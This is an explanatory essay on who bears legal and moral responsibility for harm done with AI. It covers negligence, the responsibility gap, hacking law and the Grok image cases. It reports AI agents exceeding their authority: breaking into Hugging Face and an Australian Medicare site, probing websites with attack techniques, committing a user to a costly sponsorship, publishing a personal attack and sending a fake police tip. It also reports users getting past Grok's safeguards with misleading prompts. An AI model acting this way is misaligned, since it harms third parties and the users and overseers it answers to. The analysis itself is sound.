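# Who Is Responsible for Harm Done with AI: Developers, Deployers, Users and the Store-Theft Analogy

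## The parties involved and what it means to hold them responsible

When someone is harmed through an artificial intelligence (AI) system, several parties have usually contributed, and each can blame the others. One company trained the model, the software at the system's core. Another may have built the model into a product, and a person typed the instruction. Holding a party responsible can mean blaming it, making it pay the victim or punishing it. Lawyers mostly handle the matter through tort law, the rules on wrongs for which a victim can sue. Philosophers ask when it is fair to blame anyone at all.

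The dispute sharpened in 2026 because of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running code or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that the dispute now extends to harm during testing, before a system goes on sale.

### From developer to victim

In a hypothetical case, a chain of garden centres puts a chatbot on its website, using a model it rents from an AI company. A customer asks the chatbot which weedkiller is safe to use beside a stream, follows its answer, and kills the trout in a fish farm downstream.

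The AI company is the developer, which trained the model and decided what the model can and will do. The garden-centre chain is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system into its own product or operations. The customer is the user, who gives the system its instructions. The fish farmer is the victim and never used the chatbot.

In practice, the chain of parties is often longer. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes automated hiring and credit decisions in which the company using the system, its software supplier, a cloud provider and the model's developer each have part of the information. Within each firm, an engineer, manager or director may have made the decision that led to the harm.

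One company can also have several of these roles at once. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google both develops the AI and runs the search page, so it had no outside supplier to blame. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". A company that tests its own agent before release is developer, deployer and user. OpenAI was in that position in July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, an episode mentioned in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026).

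In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, *Article 3* defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The customer with the weedkiller is therefore neither, but the garden-centre chain could count as both if it offers the chatbot under its own name. Under *Recital 83*, a company in more than one role should meet the duties of every role it fills.

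### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue about who is responsible for an AI accident often use the word "responsible" in different senses. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four senses, building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding sense of responsibility. An actor has it if their conduct was a cause of the event, even if others contributed more. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the conduct was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. In the trout case, the developer's training of the model, the chain's decision to launch the chatbot and the customer's spraying all pass this test. The rain that washed the poison into the stream also passes, which suggests that causal responsibility settles little by itself.

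Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. If the chain's web manager is assigned to test the chatbot before launch, the manager is responsible for the testing in this sense even if nothing goes wrong. To judge whether a role is a good one, Porter and colleagues ask whether its holder can perform it and whether it conflicts with the holder's other duties. An employee assigned to check ten thousand chatbot answers a day formally has that responsibility but cannot carry it out.

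Legal responsibility, or liability, is exposure to a legal sanction, whether punishment or an order to pay.

Moral responsibility comes in two steps. An event is morally *attributable* to people who were a cause of it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. It is then fair to ask them for their reasons. They are morally *accountable*, and deserve resentment or a demand for an apology, only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe one another.

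Porter and colleagues use an invented collision at sea to show how far these senses of responsibility can diverge. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship by remote control and sees another vessel in its path. Before the operator can act, the connection drops. The ship's collision-avoidance software takes over, but salt has covered the cameras and the software fails to identify the obstacle in time. Several sailors on the other vessel die.

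The operator failed to steer clear, as the job required, but is not morally responsible for that failure because there was no working link to the ship. The operator could still be to blame for staying silent if it was possible to raise an alarm. The ship's owner is more to blame for not maintaining the cameras properly, since anyone could have foreseen the danger. The manufacturer's responsibility is harder to judge. Its engineers knew that software of this kind will always misjudge some obstacles, and its responsibility depends on whether they should have recognized that this weakness was serious enough to kill someone.

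On this account, software can be a cause and have a task, but it cannot have duties, deserve blame or be liable. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and most philosophers deny that they are moral agents. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does, while others point to its lack of sentience or understanding. "The AI did it" may therefore be true as a statement about causes, but it does not settle who is liable. Companies, by contrast, are legal persons, and the prevailing view in philosophy is that they can also bear moral blame. Whether some AI harms still fall into a "responsibility gap", with no person or company who can fairly answer for them, is a separate dispute.

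### Blame, compensation and punishment

Legal and moral responsibility lead to different consequences, and a person can face one without the others.

- **Blame without a legal claim.** A student has a chatbot write love letters to a lonely classmate as a joke. The student deserves blame, and has probably broken no law.
- **A duty to compensate without blame.** A delivery driver on a job carelessly knocks down a cyclist. The employer must pay, even if it hired and trained the driver with care.
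- **Criminal guilt.** A man orders an AI agent to wipe his former employer's files. He has committed a crime, and the state can punish him whether or not the employer ever sues.

The employer's duty in the second example is vicarious liability, which is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relation to them. Criminal guilt generally requires more than civil liability. The prosecution must normally prove both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. But some regulatory offences require no guilty mind, and extreme carelessness can be enough for manslaughter. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses UK law, puts the threshold for criminal negligence at "such disregard for the life and safety of others" that it amounts to a crime.

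Compensation and punishment are also not entirely separate. American courts can add punitive damages to an award when a defendant has behaved especially badly (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023).

These distinctions matter because people often treat one kind of responsibility for AI harm as if it settled another. A developer may still owe the victim compensation even if the user deserves all the moral blame. Owing that compensation does not mean that the developer's engineers committed a crime.

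### Negligence, the usual test

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Porter and colleagues call it the "workhorse tort" of common-law countries such as the United States, England and Australia. To win a negligence claim against the garden-centre chain, the fish farmer has to prove five things.

1. **Duty.** The chain owed the farmer a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given person or group. A shop plainly owes one to its customers. Its lawyers might dispute that the duty reaches a stranger downstream.
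2. **Breach.** The chain fell short of reasonable care. Did anyone try the chatbot on questions about poisons before it went live?
3. **Factual cause.** The trout would have lived but for the breach. If the customer had already settled on the same weedkiller and would have sprayed it whatever the chatbot answered, the claim ends here.
4. **Proximate cause.** The breach was close enough to the harm for the law to attach liability to it. This usually turns on foreseeability: whether a reasonable person would have expected that kind of harm. Dead fish are a foreseeable result of bad advice about weedkiller and streams. A heart attack suffered by the farmer's accountant on seeing the year's figures is not.
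5. **Damage.** The farmer suffered a loss that the law recognises. Dead trout qualify as property damage. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue. That is awkward for many victims of AI, since a wrong answer or an unauthorised deal often costs them nothing except money.

Proximate cause is hardest to apply when the defendant's tool is an AI system. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will choose. If courts require foresight of the exact mechanism, almost nobody will be liable. Some scholars answer that courts should ask only whether some kind of failure was foreseeable, since everyone knows that AI systems go wrong. Yao accepts that this helps establish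 a duty of care, but argues that it does not help a court divide fault between developer and user.

What people can foresee also changes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, so any one of them is hard for the user to foresee. It adds that as the typical failures of agents become common knowledge, a user who ignores them will look increasingly careless.

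Under strict liability, by contrast, the defendant must pay for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. The most familiar American example is products liability. A person injured by a defective product can recover from its commercial seller by proving the defect and the injury it caused, without proving negligence.

### Three kinds of case

Whom people suspect first depends on how the harm came about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts the dangers of AI partly by who, if anyone, meant harm. In misuse the user means harm, while in a mistake nobody does. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, though the paper deliberately uses "knowingly" in a broad sense. A similar division works for blame and doesn't require settling what a machine knows.

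**A person misuses the tool.** Misuse is the deliberate use of a tool for a harmful purpose or against its terms. For example, a swindler has a chatbot write letters in the name of a pensioner's bank and uses them to talk her out of her savings. The user seems the obvious person to hold responsible. The same is true of Matthew Livelsberger, who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel after using ChatGPT, according to police, to research explosives and possible targets. Lazzaro (2025), in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, reports that the information was already available on the internet and that OpenAI said the chatbot had given warnings. Anyone who wants the developer to share the blame in such cases has to explain why another person's crime does not excuse the developer. Comparisons with a shop that leaves its goods easy to steal address this question.

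**The tool errs in ordinary use.** The trout died this way, after a customer asked a garden centre's chatbot the kind of gardening question it was there to answer. Suspicion falls first on the deployer that offered the answer. New York City was in the same position when MyCity, its chatbot for people starting and running businesses, wrongly told them they could take a cut of workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Farrar observes that nobody at City Hall had programmed it to give those answers.

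The party first suspected may not be the one responsible, though. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The court faulted the lawyers, who had not checked the citations and kept defending them after others questioned whether the cases existed. Unlike a gardener, who isn't expected to check chemistry, a lawyer is expected to check sources.

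**An agent does harm that nobody asked for.** A baker tells an AI agent to get an overdue invoice paid by Friday. While the baker sleeps, the agent finds a password in an old email, logs in to the customer's bank account and transfers the money. The baker's request was lawful, so the natural suspect is now the developer, which trained the agent and shaped what it does when ordinary methods fail.

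In practice, someone else may bear the loss. Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay that, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Users are sometimes more at fault. In February 2026 a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The person running the agent had reportedly given it broad freedom to blog and had not read the post before it was published.

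Three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, suggest thinking about AI systems the way medieval English law treated dogs, which was to look for the owner when a dog bit someone. They worry about the "wolves", dangerous systems that no identifiable person controls.

Many real incidents belong to more than one of these kinds. Shah and colleagues warn that their own categories overlap. Yao classifies the stages of an incident separately, so giving an agent a loosely defined task can be treated differently from the agent's later decision to publish an attack. The AI Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for conduct on the border between misuse and ordinary use, where a system is used outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from predictable human behaviour. The parties can be expected to dispute the label, since a developer will usually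 prefer the word "misuse" and a user the word "error".

They may not have the evidence to settle it. Jankov and Piernot find that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the settings or the documents the system used. The fish farmer might never learn whether the fatal advice came from the developer's model or from an out-of-date product sheet that the garden-centre chain had supplied. Agents can make decisions even harder to trace. Weinstock describes a single task spread across thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided anything.

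## Whether a machine's autonomy leaves nobody responsible

When an AI agent does harm that nobody asked for, everyone involved may have an honest excuse. The developer never programmed the harmful behaviour, and the user never requested it. Some philosophers conclude that such harms leave a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody can fairly be held responsible for them. Hacking law has a similar gap because it punishes only people who meant to break into a system.

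### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), an article about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. The maker of an ordinary machine is responsible for faults in its construction, and the operator is responsible for how they use it. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it gathers experience, so its maker may be unable to predict what it will do.

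Three years later, in *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons. He imagined a self-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have made clear they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. Sparrow thought that blaming them anyway would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not pick the target, and the more freedom the aircraft has, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choice.

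The shared argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has that control or foresight over what a learning machine does.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible.

A baker's AI agent collects an overdue invoice by logging in to the customer's bank account with a stolen password. The baker wanted the invoice paid but had no idea the agent would do this. The developer's engineers trained the agent on a vast number of examples, none of which mentioned this customer or this bank. Only the agent selected the transfer, and nobody can sensibly resent software.

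Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines or accept the responsibility gap. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths. But this conclusion is hard to reconcile with his argument, because if it is wrong to send out a weapon whose killings nobody can answer for, then the officer who sends one out has done wrong and can be blamed.

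### Blame for the decision to release

Many critics of the gap argument start from the earlier decision to release the system. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at midnight, but could have stopped drinking at nine. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for following responsibility for the crash back to a moment when the driver still had a choice. Similarly, a company that releases a system knowing that it cannot predict what the system will do has made a choice, and the unpredictability counts against the company.

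Tracing requires a person to foresee the general kind of harm, not its details. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open cannot know which visitor the tiger will bite, but that is no excuse. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, point out that aviation and medicine already work this way. Investigators can rarely reconstruct every step that led to a plane crash or a drug injury, yet they can still attach responsibility to decisions about design and use. But as Yao observed about negligence, general foresight does not show how to split the fault between developer and user.

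The claim that nobody has control is also too strong. A developer cannot control each step an agent takes, but it can decide which networks the agent can reach and which actions need a person's approval. The baker's agent could not have moved the money if its developer had required confirmation before every bank login.

Still, blame can be traced to an earlier decision only if that decision was a bad one. Suppose a hospital adopts a diagnostic system that, in long trials, missed fewer tumours than the hospital's radiologists did. One day it misses a tumour that any radiologist would have spotted, and the patient dies. Nobody is to blame, because the hospital was right to adopt the system even though it knew such a death would eventually happen. But medicine produced blameless deaths long before it used software. When a patient died from an unforeseeable reaction to a good drug, people called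 it an accident and argued about compensation, and few thought it showed a gap in moral responsibility.

A harder problem is that tracing can assign the wrong amount of blame. The baker's agent did something that looks like theft, but its developer may have been careless at worst. Careless people deserve less blame than thieves, so some of the blame that a human thief would have deserved now belongs to nobody. This is less troubling than it first appears, because nobody had a dishonest plan to get away with. It matters much more in criminal law, where prosecuting a serious offence often depends on finding such a plan.

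### Answering for harm without being at fault

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate has treated several problems as one. A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot understand or explain to one another what they did with the system. A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from the institutions that act on them. An active responsibility gap exists before any harm occurs, when engineers and managers do not recognise that preventing it is their job.

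Closing one responsibility gap can leave the others open. The hospital could pay the dead patient's family generously and still be unable to tell them why the software missed the tumour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want designers to keep AI under "meaningful human control", which means that a system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and that at least one person should understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

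Maximilian Kiener, writing on Oxford University's *Practical Ethics* blog, begins with a case in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a penny to a live plug, and her mother stepped in. Kiener accepts much of the gap argument's claim about foresight, since people know that Alexa can make bad suggestions but not when it will or how to guard against them. He denies that this settles who owes what to the victim. A responsible person, in his sense, is someone whom others can ask to explain what happened. That person may have a good explanation and deserve no blame, but still owes the explanation and perhaps an apology.

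Kiener wants the public to decide in advance who must answer to whom, when blame is due and who pays. Deciding in advance strengthens his case, because a company that knows it will have to answer for its product can choose not to sell it, and so has little reason to call that responsibility unfair.

Explanations are easy to give, so a company might offer an apology in place of money. Kiener guards against this by treating compensation separately. A developer may not know why its model acted as it did, but it can still explain what it tested and why it thought the system was ready. The victim of a careless release needs this information more than an account of the model's inner workings.

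### Blaming or punishing the machine

Killoran and Park argue against blaming the machine, even when people have good excuses. They say that responsibility requires a capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair, and that AI systems have none of these. Sparrow gives a narrower reason, which is that punishment has to be something the punished party can suffer, and he doubted that a machine could suffer.

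In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch took seriously the idea of convicting an AI system itself. Courts already convict companies, which have no minds of their own, by treating employees' mental states as the company's, so lacking a mind does not automatically rule out conviction. By convicting an AI system, a court could publicly acknowledge that the victim was wronged. Destroying a valuable system would also give its owner a reason to be more careful with the next one.

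Abbott and Sarch nevertheless decided against punishing AI. As Voss (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, they found that it would require enormous changes to the law, while smaller adjustments and more civil liability would secure most of the benefit. The comparison with companies also fails in practice. A fine takes money that a company's shareholders want to keep, but an AI agent has no money, and its owner can start another copy an hour after a court orders its deletion. Any effective penalty would have to hurt the owner, so the court may as well proceed against the owner directly.

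An art collective gave a bot $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random goods on illegal online markets, and in 2014 it bought ten ecstasy pills. Swiss police seized the bot in January 2015. Voss recounts that they held it for three months, then dropped the case and returned everything except the drugs.

Killoran and Park see some use in public anger at AI as a clue to which human decisions went wrong. A patient who complains that "I couldn't change what it decided" has probably dealt with an institution that gave software too much authority. Someone who protests that "the system just did it" may be reacting to a design that hides how the system makes decisions. In either case, an investigator should move on from the machine to the people who built or installed it.

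### Hacking law and the missing intent

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is broad. Voss, a software developer rather than a lawyer, summarises it in four elements: someone got into a computer, without authorisation, on purpose, and something bad resulted. Merely obtaining information can count as something bad. But the access must be intentional, even under the versions of the offence that cover reckless or accidental damage, so an engineer who carelessly releases an agent has not committed the crime.

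*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Voss finds this result absurd and compares it to a case in which someone builds a bot, tells it to make as much money as possible and lets it go, and the bot robs a bank. Voss thinks it cannot be right that no crime has taken place because the owner never mentioned a bank.

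Lawyers have tried several ways to supply the missing intent. A man who orders his dog to attack a neighbour is guilty of the attack, but only because he had the intent himself. Weil argues that vicarious liability does not help either, because a model is neither a person nor an employee. He adds that the rule has limits even for humans. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to beat up a romantic rival. An agent that pursues its assigned goal by forbidden means falls between these two cases, because it is doing its job but disobeying instructions.

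Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose a more direct solution in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). They argue that courts have never been able to observe intent directly and have always inferred or imputed it to decide who is responsible. Courts could therefore attribute an AI agent's acts to the people behind it without pretending that the agent is a person. Voss likes the idea but notes that no existing law implements it.

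In the closest lawsuit to this problem, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser agent logged in to customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but not Amazon's. Amazon won an injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court put it on hold and heard arguments in June. Because Perplexity sent its agent to Amazon deliberately, the case cannot settle who is responsible when an agent goes somewhere nobody meant it to go.

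Weil's claim that "no one could be liable" is most convincing for hacking offences. Victims can also sue under the Act, but only over conduct that violates it, so they face the same requirement of intent. In negligence, by contrast, a careless defendant can lose without having intended anything. Learning machines don't make the gap in criminal law inevitable. Legislatures already punish some reckless conduct, including some that causes death, and could make it an offence to run an agent with reckless disregard for whose systems it might enter. It is harder to say whether they should, because a broad offence might deter researchers who test agents for this behaviour.

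### The breach of the Medicare statistics site

These arguments apply to an Australian case from June 2026, in which an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures from Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government later released to parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the Medicare site, that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

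Assigning blame requires knowing who was running the agent, and the accounts differ. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's research team had "used an internal model" to look into public medicine spending, which sounds as if someone at the company wanted the figures. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the episode "during internal training and evaluation", which suggests an exercise whose answer nobody may have wanted. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of such runs.

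In both versions, OpenAI trained the model, deployed it and set its task, so it was developer, deployer and user. This makes the gap argument much less persuasive, because there was no outside customer whose unforeseeable choices could excuse OpenAI.

OpenAI's remaining defence is that its models "took actions we did not intend". There is no reason to doubt this, but the company had more control than the phrase suggests. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the internal model lacked the safeguards on its public products. Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the breach is harder to judge. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that agents doing routine data-fetching tasks in May and June probed other websites with real attack techniques, such as inserting database commands into a site's inputs. It linked them to groups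 of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. If this attribution is right, the Medicare breach was part of a pattern. OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August, so the fair criticism is that it should have been monitoring its agents.

Some researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found code in archived copies of the site that sent visitors to a guest entrance with no login. The files the agent supposedly wrote might have been chart images that the site produced for everyone. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was unclear whether this was "a hack in the normal sense of the term". Three days later OpenAI conceded that its models had accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to. OpenAI's description of the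 test file is also hard to reconcile with the agent merely following the site's own directions.

The doubts would still matter in a criminal court. Under Australia's Criminal Code, the basic offence of unauthorised access covers only data behind an access control system, and the prosecution must show that the defendant intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. If the guest entrance was open, the charge could fail because there was no such system. Even if it was locked, prosecutors would need someone at OpenAI who had that intention and knowledge in June, and nothing public points to such a person. Under the Code, a court can find intention in a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, but an employee, agent or officer of the company must have carried out the act, and it is doubtful that software counts as any of these. Albanese said the government would seek urgent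 advice on whether any offences had occurred and whether to involve the federal police.

A negligence claim would face the usual obstacle to recovering purely economic losses, since the known harm is mainly staff time and a website outage. If Services Australia recovers nothing, the agent's autonomy may have little to do with it, because a careless human contractor who caused the same disruption could avoid paying for the same reason.

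OpenAI did answer for the breach in something like Kiener's sense. It published an apology, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new safety measures, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. However, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and the company did not write to Services Australia until 10 September, when it used an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email. Albanese objected to both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice. The gap argument does not excuse OpenAI here, because people decided when and where to send that email.

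### "The AI did it" as a defence

In civil law, California has addressed the gap with AB 316, a statute in force since January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that their conduct did not cause it or that someone else was at fault.

The statute therefore removes one defence without creating a new duty to pay. The baker's developer could not defend itself in a Californian court merely by saying that the agent acted alone. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to raid a bank account, and the customer would have to answer that argument with evidence. AB 316 also has no effect on criminal cases, as Voss notes, and cannot establish intent where nobody had any.

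Defendants do not always blame the machine. UnitedHealth, an American insurer, faces a lawsuit alleging that an algorithm wrongly denied care to elderly patients. Killoran and Park report that the company says human reviewers made all the coverage decisions. A rule against blaming the AI would not help a court test that defence.

U.S. federal officials have taken a position similar to California's. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, a White House task force told AI companies to report such incidents and repair any harm. It warned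 that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

These statements make it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by blaming its software, but they don't establish which company a judge should order to pay. Stanciuc notes that it is still unclear whether the business that built a model or the one that used it is to blame. Several bills in Congress would place more of the blame on developers.

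### The word "rogue"

Press reports often call agents like the one in the Medicare case "rogue". White uses the word, and it appears in Stanciuc's headline. OpenAI prefers "misaligned model activity", a phrase that Coker (2026) cites in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

The objection to "rogue" is that it portrays the machine as a wrongdoer that escaped the control of someone blameless. Killoran and Park make the same complaint about "autonomous", which they say institutions can use as a defence. The Medicare agent does not fit that description well, because it was working on the task OpenAI had set and had not escaped from anyone. "Rogue" also suggests an isolated event, whereas Transluce's findings point to a recurring pattern.

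The word "rogue" is still useful because it separates an agent that gets around obstacles on its own from a tool used by a criminal, a difference most readers grasp immediately. Albanese described an agent that met repeated blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". "Misaligned model activity" gives little hint that anyone's server was involved. In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, Chesterman (2026) separates the many agent mistakes that the law can handle from cases where delegation turns into loss of control. "Rogue" suits the second group better, including the agents that got out of a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

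Calling someone "rogue" need not excuse anybody. Newspapers called Jérôme Kerviel a rogue trader after his bets cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion. In 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed the bank to €1 million because the bank's weak controls had helped cause the loss.

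## The case for holding users responsible

When someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, it is easy to find a responsible human, because that person typed the request. The argument for blaming them is much older than AI:

1. The user chose the harmful end.
2. The user knew it was wrong.
3. The tool only made the end easier to reach.
4. So the user is responsible for the result.

Criminal law extends this reasoning to people, sometimes treating a human being as the tool. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes an old English case in which a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and, suspecting nothing, gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, while his wife was not guilty of any crime. Since Saunders was not excused for acting through an unwitting person, the law is unlikely to excuse someone for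 acting through software.

But the argument shows only that the user is responsible. To escape blame, a company must also show that the user's crime clears everyone else who made it possible, because more than one person can be responsible for the same crime. Two people who rob a bank together, for example, are each guilty of the whole robbery.

### Grok and the pen

In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into the social network X, began granting many requests to alter photographs that other people had posted. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, reports that a user could ask it to put a woman "in a transparent bikini". Some of the people pictured appeared to be children.

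An X account called DogeDesigner argued that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen for bad writing, according to VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users*. Musk replied that "anyone using Grok to make illegal content will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. X's safety account repeated the warning.

Musk was right that people who order illegal images should face the law. But comparing them to uploaders leaves out xAI's part in making the image. An uploader already has the illegal picture, while a Grok user can supply an innocent photograph and a short sentence, and xAI's model makes the illegal part. Comparing Grok to a pen has the same flaw, because xAI could refuse a particular request, which a pen manufacturer has no chance to do. In Silverman (2026), *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, a company spokesperson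 says its software screens every prompt before Grok makes an image and checks every output afterwards.

xAI carried out part of Musk's threat in July 2026 by suing Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts and used "misleading prompts" to get around Grok's safeguards (Quartz, 2026). By late August xAI had sued a second user, an Arkansas photographer facing more than 200 charges, according to the OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026).

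Lawsuits against individual users cannot keep up with the number of images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Silverman takes these figures from a complaint that the state of Oregon filed in November 2026. Oregon also alleges that xAI has filed more than 135,000 child exploitation reports with the national clearing house since 2025, and that fewer than 13,500 of them initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. If that is right, xAI was calling for action against users while failing to give investigators the information they needed to pursue them.

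Virginia sued on the same day as Oregon. SpaceX, whose AI companies formerly used the xAI name, answered both states by blaming people who broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Musk had answered critics in much the same way in January. Both cases were unresolved in early December, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). The states allege, among other things, that the companies misled consumers about those safeguards. Blaming users is a weak answer to that claim, because the companies made the statements themselves.

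Other efforts to keep responsibility away from the company have also gone badly. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that in September a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations, or to move it to Texas. Minnesota now bans apps and websites that let people generate such images without consent, and can fine the companies behind them $500,000. xAI tried and failed to block the law, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

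### What terms of use can settle

Companies that blame users nearly always cite their terms of use, a contract in which the user promises, among other things, not to do anything illegal with the product. If the user breaks the promise, the company can close the account or sue, as xAI did with Harwood. The terms can also help show that the user knew the conduct was forbidden.

Terms of use have much less effect on a victim who never agreed to them. If a stranger uploads a woman's photograph to Grok, she has made no promise to xAI about that photograph. Erika Hilton, a Brazilian lawmaker quoted by Chan, argued that a person's right to their own image "cannot be transferred through the 'terms of use' of a social network".

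Some victims do have accounts, and xAI has used its terms to dispute where they can sue. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York. The company sued her in Texas, arguing that the terms required her to bring her case there, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Winning that argument would not show that anyone misused Grok.

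A user who clicked "agree" may not be bound by every later version of the terms. In a Grok lawsuit covered by KQED, a California public broadcaster, one plaintiff had opened his account in March 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to future changes. Courts disagree about such cases, and the outcome often depends on what the sign-up screen looked like.

### A fraudster and a lawyer

The tool argument is strongest when the user is a fraudster. Reuters journalists asked Grok for a scam email aimed at elderly people, and it wrote one inviting them to click for "heartwarming stories of seniors we've helped". Every premise would hold for someone who sent that email to steal money. Prosecutors would also have the chat log as a written record of the plan.

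*The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers whether the user, the developer, the AI agent and any people the agent hires would be liable in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 results, it finds clear liability in only one, for the user who deliberately orders a crime. It finds no liability in nine, but five of those are for the AI agent itself, which no court could convict.

Liability is less clear when the agent does more than the fraudster ordered. The paper suggests that users are liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as a possibility. English courts once applied that rule to accomplices, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned it in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of the accomplice's intent. If an agent told to send scam emails went on to plant malware, the fraudster would therefore have a better defence than the paper suggests.

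A fraudster may also be impossible to find. People can hide their location, or run a freely available model on their own computer without an account. The user is still to blame in such cases, but the victim cannot recover money from them and will look for someone else to pay.

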